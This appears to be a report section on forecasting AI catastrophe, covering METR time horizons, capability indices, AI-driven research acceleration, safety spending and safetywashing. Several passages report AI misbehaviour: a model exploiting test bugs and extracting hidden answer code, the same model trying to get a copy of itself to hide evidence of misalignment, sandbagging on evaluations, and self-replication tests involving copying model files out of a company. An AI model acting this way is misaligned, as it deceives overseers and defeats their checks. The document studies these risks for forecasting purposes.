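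The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a bigger change in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, at least most of a decade away. By November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

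The researcher Ege Erdil still expects full automation to take longer. In a debate that Patel published the same month, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave 2040 as his median date. He also gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself quickly enough to surpass every human expert before 2029.

Patel and Erdil were forecasting capabilities. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has also become more worried about the danger itself. He now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). Some readers will take "meaningful" to mean 2% and others 40%, so nobody will be able to say how accurate the warning was.

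### The case for direct predictions

A direct prediction estimates the probability of the harm itself, whereas someone who tracks test scores or safety budgets still has to work out what they imply about catastrophe. However, the predicted outcome is often less clear than it sounds. The AI researchers and LEAP's experts both gave 10%, but the researchers' figure includes disempowerment at any date, while the LEAP figure covers only mass death by 2100 after rapid progress. Forecasters can largely fix this by stating the outcome, deadline and conditions whenever they give a probability.

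Forecasters can also combine all the evidence, including evidence that nobody has turned into an indicator. But they may all rely on the same evidence, or on each other's forecasts. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which 241 language models answered the AI Impacts question. The median answer was 10.0%, and 90% of the answers were between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models probably agree so closely because they repeat published polls from their training data. Human experts read those polls too. Written explanations help show whether forecasters agree for different reasons or are repeating one argument, and both the tournament and LEAP collected them.

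Finally, governments can use a numerical forecast to compare AI with other dangers. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, so even a 2% chance of losing them amounts to 16 million expected deaths. Sarma and colleagues reply that officials learn little from a 20% forecast about whether a particular policy would change the risk. They recommend conditional forecasts, which the Delphi study included. Its experts put 18 of the 24 risks above 10%, but only five if governments and companies adopt reasonable, cost-effective safeguards.

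Conditional forecasts can still mislead, because a policy may both reduce danger and be a response to it. The institute is using the strategy game Freeciv to study whether AI forecasters can tell the two apart. Alexander explains that researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

### The case against

The obvious objection to these forecasts is that nobody can score them in time to use the result. Suppose one forecast gives a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 and another gives 0.08%. If 2030 passes safely, the evidence favours the second forecast by a factor of only 1.11. Bolder forecasts are easier to test. Three safe years would count against Williams's 70% by a factor of more than three, provided there was no regulation or slowdown.

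Defenders can reply that forecasts of smaller harms and nearer dates offer a partial check. LEAP's experts give even odds that the event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, if it happens at all, will happen by 2035, so their judgement about harm can be tested within a decade. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave 1% and experts 9%. These checks are less reassuring because accuracy on the first 38 questions did not correlate with any view of long-run risk.

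A second problem is that some of the probabilities are tiny. It takes about 300 independent trials to have a 95% chance of seeing a 1% event once, and we can observe only one world. People also have little practice in telling 0.1% from 0.01%. But many of the estimates are not that small, and a decision may not need much precision. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction is about 1 in 260, which would justify a lot of spending on prevention. An official deciding whether to act at all may make the same choice at 0.38% as at 3%. The difference matters more when the official has to decide how much economic growth to give up.

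The lack of a close reference class is harder to overcome. Forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened. Their starting figure is very low if they compare AI to earlier technologies, none of which has killed a tenth of humanity, and much higher if they compare it to the arrival of a more capable species. Forecasters can at least try several comparisons and state which ones they used, so that others can see where they disagree. Indicators have the same problem, because nobody can check their likelihood ratios against past AI catastrophes.

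## What does the growth of AI capabilities tell us about risk?

Capabilities have by far the most data of the four families of indicators. Developers publish test scores with almost every new model, and outside groups run their own tests. The link with risk also looks simple, since a model that cannot plan a cyberattack cannot carry one out. But another high score is less informative than the speed of improvement or evidence that connects a score to something dangerous.

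### The time horizon

METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs, not how long the model runs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant for real work.

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can mark the results. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then makes six attempts at every task, and METR fits a curve to the results:

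P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, the 50% horizon was about 17.4 hours and the 80% horizon was about 3.1 hours. That makes β about 0.8, so the curve implies 91% success on one-hour tasks and 99% success only on tasks of about three and a half minutes. But METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more short tasks.

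How reliable a model must be to pose a risk depends on the danger. Someone looking for a software flaw can let a model try a hundred times and needs only one success. A long plan requires much higher reliability because every step must work. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* points out that an agent with 95% reliability at each step completes all 20 steps of a task only 36% of the time.

People often misread the time horizon. METR's professionals are new to each task, so a two-hour horizon corresponds to what a freelancer could do in two hours on an unfamiliar project. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

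### How fast is it growing?

Metavert lists these values from METR's data file:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
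| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

The doubling time is the time between two models divided by the number of times the horizon doubled between them. From Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Mythos Preview, the horizon grew by a factor of 17.4/4.9, or 3.55. The base-2 logarithm of 3.55 is 1.83, so the horizon doubled 1.83 times in five months, or once every 2.7 months.

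Two models are too few for a reliable estimate. The interval for the later model's horizon runs from 8.5 to 55.1 hours, which implies a doubling time of 6.3 months at the low end and 1.4 months at the high end. METR instead fits a line through all the leading models since 2023 and gets a doubling time of 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158. At that rate the horizon grows about sevenfold in a year, and the interval gives a range of about fivefold to elevenfold.

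METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more trustworthy than its estimates of the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But the horizons rose by 28% to 47% once the analysis included people's failed attempts, and a consistent error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

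Progress can be uneven even when AI time horizons double at a steady rate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, whereas difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

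If the 129-day trend has continued since April, the best models of December 2026 should have a horizon of about 64 hours. METR could not confirm this with the tasks used for the table. Only five of the 228 take a person 16 hours or more, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Analysis choices also affect the estimates more when few difficult tasks remain. METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones.

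In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker where the work needs judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful.

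### Combined indices and government tests

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Each model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and a computer finds the values that best reproduce the published scores:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

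The index can compare two models tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models were tested on both. It can therefore continue when an individual benchmark stops being useful. Its units are arbitrary, so the trend matters more than the level.

Epoch AI estimates that the index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Fourteen points a year would then mean 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 130 days, which is almost exactly METR's figure. This only weakly confirms METR's figure, because the rule of thumb comes from models that METR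 had tested.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, concentrates on AI abilities that could do harm. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) estimated that the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. Models completed half of the institute's apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. These figures are a year old, but unlike a general index, they describe a specific danger.

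### How quickly tests expire

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When its top level, Tier 4, launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had yet solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI declared the tier saturated 14 months after its launch.

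ARC-AGI-3 became outdated even faster. This test puts a model in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that when the test launched in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored below 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

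A developer can argue that its model is too weak to be dangerous only if there is a relevant test that the model fails. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.6 saturated all of Anthropic's cyber evaluations. A perfect score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, but the developer can no longer use that test to show that it is safe.

### From a score to a harm

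A capable model causes harm only if its abilities carry over from tests to real-world use, either someone misuses it or it acts harmfully on its own, and the defences fail. A rising test score is not direct evidence about any of these conditions.

Epoch AI tested whether benchmark scores carry over to its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) had six recent models do tasks that its staff do, and graded the results by hand. On every task, all six models fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie at the top of Epoch AI's own index. On research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings.

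Naam finds a large gap inside the AI companies too, between benchmark projections and results on the work that staff actually assign to AI. On that work, models reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for impossible or ambiguous requests. The task lengths projected from benchmarks are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

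Part of this gap is expected. METR's human times come from people new to the project, and a specialist can be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained. The company figures could also understate progress. OpenAI warns that its staff may give models different tasks as the models improve, and if those tasks are harder, success rates will rise more slowly than ability.

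AI's effect on misuse risk depends on how much it adds to what a person could do without it. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* by giving 153 novices tasks in a real laboratory that together resemble the process of making a virus from genetic material. Some could use AI models, while the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

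Those percentages come from four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers' pooled estimate was that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent virologists, even though they did well on written biology tests. It is much weaker evidence about the models of December 2026. On METR's trend, time horizons have grown about sixteenfold since mid-2025, although they measure software work rather than laboratory skill.

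People who want to misuse a model must also get past its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute did so with every system it tested, but this was becoming harder. Its experts needed about ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. The risk of misuse can therefore grow more slowly than capability, at least while companies keep control of their models.

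Finally, defenders can use the same capabilities. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI that finds software vulnerabilities, which helps both the attacker and the company that wants to fix them. Whether harm follows depends partly on whether the attacker exploits a vulnerability before the company fixes it, which a capability score doesn't measure.

Loss of control requires no human attacker, so capability scores are more directly relevant to it. A model that cannot evade its operators poses little danger of this kind, whatever its inclinations. In a June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) considered limited capability a more important barrier to catastrophic loss of control than alignment (how far a model's aims match its developers' intentions). It expected alignment to matter more as models improve.

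### Why scores can be too low or too high

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, for example by giving it better tools, clearer instructions or more time. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. A change of setup alone moved GPT-6.2 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by almost 30 points. flyingpenguin's *LLM Falling Down, Falling Down* describes a June 2026 evaluation in which the UK AI Security Institute found that scores in software, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity depended on how much computation the model could use. A score is therefore closer to a lower limit on a model's capability than an upper one, especially when an attacker may have months to find a better setup.

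Cheating can make a model seem more capable than it is. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in METR's tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. If METR counts cheating as failure, the model's time horizon is about 11.3 hours. The figure rises to 71 hours if METR discards those attempts, and to more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR considered none of these measurements robust.

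A model may also recognise that it is being tested and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave better than it would in real use. Chan and colleagues warn that tests for misaligned behaviour may therefore underestimate the problem. This bias could grow if each new model is better at spotting tests, and measured misbehaviour would then fall even if real behaviour had not improved.

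METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation, and OpenAI reported an incident in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. METR still found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so visible, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. The rate of observed misbehaviour is therefore a poor leading indicator, because it is unclear what a rise or a fall would mean for risk.

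### Precursory capabilities

A precursory capability is an ability that a model needs on the way to a more dangerous one, and that testers can look for earlier. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) proposes breaking each dangerous capability into these components and sorting them into zones by how close they are to a red line. Developers would tell government AI safety institutes about these abilities as soon as they find them in internal tests, before releasing the model. The idea resembles Cremer and Whittlestone's canaries, which are milestones for the whole field rather than for a particular model.

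*RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025) divides self-replication into obtaining money and computing power, copying the model's own files out of the company, running them on new machines, and keeping them running. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a more than 50% chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, but it still struggled with identity checks and setting up copies that would last. The UK AI Security Institute later reported that success rates on its self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

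These tests are more relevant to risk than a general index, because each one corresponds to a known route to harm. But an average over the components can be misleading. If a plan has four independent stages and a model succeeds at each 90% of the time, it completes the plan 66% of the time. If it always succeeds at three stages and always fails at the fourth, its average is 75% but it never completes the plan. Testers therefore learn most from the component where the model scores lowest. But they can be wrong about the route, since a model might find one that doesn't require the missing ability.

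### Measuring the automation of AI research

AI that speeds up AI research could make every other dangerous capability arrive sooner. Sarma and colleagues consider the size of this speedup the leading indicator most relevant to rapid capability gains.

Chan and colleagues propose 14 ways to measure the automation of AI research. They are interested in the "oversight gap", the difference between how much human oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen the gap if AI produces more code than people can check, or narrow it if AI takes over routine work and people spend the time saved on checking.

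| Metric | What it would measure | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Research evaluations | How well AI does research tasks | Companies, outside testers |
| Human–AI comparisons | Whether people, AI or mixed teams do best | Companies, outside researchers |
| Oversight red-teaming | Share of staged sabotage that safeguards catch | Companies |
| Misalignment evaluations | Tendency to deceive, sabotage or cheat | Companies, outside testers |
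| Compute efficiency | Fall in computation needed for a given score | Companies, outside researchers |
| Staff surveys | How much faster researchers think AI makes them | Companies, using surveys from third parties |
| High-stakes decisions | AI's part in choices such as which model to train | Companies, in confidence to governments |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on checking and other activities | Companies, using software from third parties |
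| Oversight retrospectives | Share of AI-produced work with defects | Companies |
| Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to undermine research | Companies, in confidence to governments |
| Headcount | Number of researchers and spread of performance | Companies, or third parties from public sources |
| Use of compute | How computing power is divided among activities | Companies, or third parties from public sources |
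| Capital share | Computing as a share of research spending | Companies, in confidence to governments |
| Permission lists | What AI may do without human approval | Companies |

Companies already publish many research and misalignment evaluations, but the research evaluations mostly cover software engineering. Chan and colleagues think three questions are neglected: whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research, how automation affects oversight, and how much automation is actually happening. To compare safety and capabilities research, companies could start with separate evaluations and staff surveys for safety teams. For oversight, they could start by tracking AI systems' permissions, how researchers spend their time, and AI's role in major decisions. Checking past AI work for defects takes more effort but measures the oversight gap most directly.

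Most of these metrics are ambiguous on their own. For example, a smaller research staff could result from automation or a shortage of money. The warning is much clearer if AI takes a larger part in major decisions while defects in its work also increase. Outsiders can estimate headcount and compute use, but nearly all information about oversight has to come from inside the companies.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

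The most detailed outside investigation so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that it was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own capability index showed a speedup of 1.9 times (interval 1.5 to 2.8). It also reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. On the simplest reading, the company would have sped up by a factor of only about 1.2 without AI.

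Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding newer internal models to the public ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. An indicator based only on public releases may therefore lag behind progress inside the companies.

The estimate is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that METR also depends on the company's cooperation for access. METR acknowledges that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and that progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison period. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs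 explains much of the acceleration. The staff polls, in which Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster, are even weaker evidence. METR treated them as very weak because a speedup for one employee doesn't imply the same speedup for the company.

According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that it had found no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed the unusually high score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment.

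On 29 November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, said recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The situation may have changed within weeks, and AI may also be helping the lab release models more often without making its capability index rise faster. The October report is stronger evidence of the size of any effect because it included measurements, but the November remark is a reason to repeat them soon.

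OpenAI publishes some of the most useful data because it repeats the same measurements. Its *Research acceleration* estimates that agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those of four to eight hours. Success varied widely by type of task, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. OpenAI wants governments to require every lab to report such data.

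None of these success rates measures how well AI chooses what to research, which may be the hardest part to automate. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model being tested designed the experiments and drew conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments so that coding skill would not affect the comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by 24 recruited experts. AI models' efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

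METR's finding that models could not design a useful evaluation seems to conflict with the TasteVal result, but the two tests measure different things. In TasteVal the researchers had already chosen the problem, while METR's models had to decide what was worth measuring. Staff at OpenAI still attribute most of the main ideas behind its latest models to people. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, one of the company's specialists in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, claimed to judge ideas better than the AI but was not at all sure that this would last.

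## What does spending on safety research tell us about risk?

Rapid capability growth is less worrying if safety work keeps up with it. Safety spending is a convenient measure of this because it can be counted from year to year, but the term can refer to grants from philanthropists, government budgets, or the staff and computing power that developers assign to safety. Some people also use the number of published papers as a stand-in. You can't add these measures together, because the same dollar may appear in a donor's total, a research institute's budget and the acknowledgements of a paper.

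### Grants

Eleven philanthropic funders gave roughly $550 million for AI safety in 2025 and expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. Both totals combine the funders' own announcements with estimates of what they do not publish. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, accounts for $400 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total, so its decisions largely determine the trend.

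The threefold rise is partly extrapolation. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed about $177 million in the first half of 2026, and the total assumes that it will direct the same amount in the second half. The total also includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI, but its programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as model safety. Coefficient Giving's 2025 figure leaves out any undisclosed grants.

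Some money is also counted twice, since Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, another of the eleven. Adding figures from recipients would increase the double counting. For example, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces commitments to FAR.AI, a research organisation, from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, all already on the list of funders.

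### Government budgets

Governments tend to announce safety programmes separately and give a single figure for several years of funding. Britain's AI Security Institute and its Alignment Project together have about $159 million, and the British research agency ARIA has a $74 million programme. Canada's institute has $36.5 million and Australia's about $20 million. With smaller American and European programmes, the total is roughly $340 million. Annual spending must be much lower, and the announcements rarely separate money for research from money for testing models or advising ministers.

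Adding up programme totals can also count the same money twice. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four Canadian projects that belong to both the Canadian institute's research programme and the British-led Alignment Project, so CIFAR's $1 million may appear in both totals.

These sums are small beside other government spending on AI. According to Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026*, the potential value of the US Defense Department's AI contracts reached $90.7 billion, about 270 times the $340 million. Potential value is the most the department might pay, not what it has spent.

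### Staff and computing power inside the companies

The developers have the largest budgets but publish the least about how much goes to safety. Anthropic has released the most useful figure so far. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety. The share was 12% for research carried out by AI. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and evaluations as examples of safety work.

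Anthropic calls the figures conservative because, when work helped safety and capability equally, it counted that work as capability work. It also points out that safety research usually needs less computing power than training large models. Safety research could therefore use a small share of computing power but a much larger share of researchers' time. But Anthropic's three new measurements cover automation, the oversight of AI agents and computing power, not staff. The company's draft prospectus for investors did not disclose spending on safety research either, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

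The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* puts the company's computing and infrastructure costs at $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026. If two-thirds of that went to research and the July week was typical, safety received roughly $360 million in those six months, nearly two-thirds of what all eleven philanthropic funders gave in all of 2025. The research share is a guess, but even if it is badly wrong, a total that leaves out developers will miss a large part of safety spending.

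The 6% covers only one week, so it can't yet serve as a leading indicator. It could become one, since Anthropic intends to publish the measures regularly. Anthropic also says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor the measures.

OpenAI's best-known figure for safety research is its July 2023 promise to give a new "superalignment" team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. In May 2024 the team's two leaders left and OpenAI disbanded it. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the promised amount would have become a smaller share of the company's computing power. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. If OpenAI's capacity grew at the same rate, 20% of its 2023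 capacity would be about 0.6% of its capacity three years later.

In August 2026 the 20% figure reappeared with a different meaning. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) describes a new system for watching models during training and use. The system adds about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitors, so if it monitored a tenth of the company's computing, the total cost would rise by about 2%. The headline of Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* refers to 20% of companies' resources, but the article explains that OpenAI is not devoting a fifth of its chips, budget or researchers to alignment.

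### Publications

Papers are easier to count than dollars because they are public, but someone has to decide which ones are about safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, wrote its own definition because no authoritative one existed (*How we define AI safety tools*). ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers released about 45,000 safety-related articles from 2018 to 2023, about 2% of all AI research.

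A rough update using ETO's newer data puts safety research at a little under 3% of AI articles. ETO's *AI safety* reports that American organisations contributed to 11,829 safety articles from 2019 to 2024, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* counts nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, roughly 10% of AI research, which implies about 2 million AI articles.

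In a different count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences, based on their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 (0.3%) to 999 in 2026 (8.3%), with one of the 2026 conferences still to come.

Most of the gap between 3% and 8.3% comes from the dates, because the conference count includes two more years of rapid growth. From 2019 to 2024, 585 of the 31,566 conference papers, or 1.9%, were about safety, which is below ETO's share for the same years.

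Both counts miss research that companies keep to themselves, and the conference count also misses preprints and blog posts, where much safety work appears. For example, the conference count includes only nine papers on AI control, the study of how to use models safely even if they are misaligned. Comparing companies is even harder. *How much of AI labs research is safety* compares 59 blog posts from OpenAI and 86 from Anthropic with 233 papers from Google DeepMind, and advises readers to discount the differences because companies differ in their reasons for listing papers and writing blog posts.

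### How far the ratio moves

Safety's share of total spending seems more informative than the raw amount, because it accounts for the industry's growth. But the share depends heavily on what counts as safety. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) calls for developers to publish audited accounts of how they use their computing power. In its invented example, 64 of every 100 units go to capabilities research, 4 to other research and 4 to safeguard classifiers, which are programs that screen for misuse. Most of the rest serves customers.

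A narrow definition of safety covers only the 4 units of other research. A broader one adds the classifiers. The broadest also includes work that makes a model both safer and more useful, such as training it to follow instructions. Suppose this work makes up a quarter of capabilities research, or 16 units.

| What counts as safety | Safety units | Share of all computing power | Capability units per safety unit |
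|---|---|---|---|
| Other research only | 4 | 4% | 16 |
| Plus safeguard classifiers | 8 | 8% | 8 |
| Plus work that serves both aims | 24 | 24% | 2 |

The safety share rises sixfold and the ratio of safety to capability rises eightfold, although every chip is used as before. The share also depends on which total is used. The 4 units are 4% of all computing power but 5.9% of research computing, the kind of total used for Anthropic's 6%. A forecaster asked about a future with high AI investment and little safety spending needs to know which definitions apply.

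Dollar totals are also incomplete. Our World in Data's commonly used series *Annual private investment in artificial intelligence* (2024) leaves out listed companies, corporate research budgets, government funding and data centres, so a ratio based on it would exclude most of what Google and Microsoft spend. For scale, Anthropic alone spent $7.33 billion on computing in 2025, about 13 times what the eleven funders gave that year.

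Safety grants should rise about 3.2-fold from 2025 to 2026, but Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs rose 3.8-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Safety funding can therefore fall further behind AI companies' spending even in a record year for grants.

Companies could also improve the ratio by relabelling work, especially if a law depended on it. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose treating doubtful cases as capabilities research, because they would rather misclassify some harmless work than let harmful work through. That rule makes sense for limiting capabilities research, but using it to measure safety spending would give too low a figure.

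Audits would help only up to a point. Dean and Larsen (2026) argue in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that the extra checks in the full version of the disclosure proposal could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. An auditor could then easily tell whether capabilities research had fallen from 64 units to 20. But 6% of 64 units is almost 4 units, as much as the whole narrow safety budget in the example.

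### Safetywashing

Even when spending is reported honestly, people can disagree about whether a project makes AI safer or simply more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) addresses this question empirically by testing whether models score higher on safety benchmarks merely because they are more capable.

They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put every benchmark on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. If B is a model's rescaled score on a benchmark and w is that benchmark's weight, the model's overall score is:

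capabilities score = w₁B₁ + w₂B₂ + … + w₁₂B₁₂

This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models. Finally, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capabilities score and by results on each safety benchmark, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the more capable model is always the safer one, and −100% means the reverse. They treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

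| Safety benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Accurate answers about long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Fair decisions about different groups | 33.2% |
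| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get past safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to capability. A company could therefore train a larger model and present its higher TruthfulQA score as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing. But the more capable models were also more sycophantic and knew more that could help somebody build a weapon.

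It is hard to guess which benchmarks have the problem. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across chat models because it rewards accuracy as well as calibration. A measure of calibration alone had a correlation of only 20.1%.

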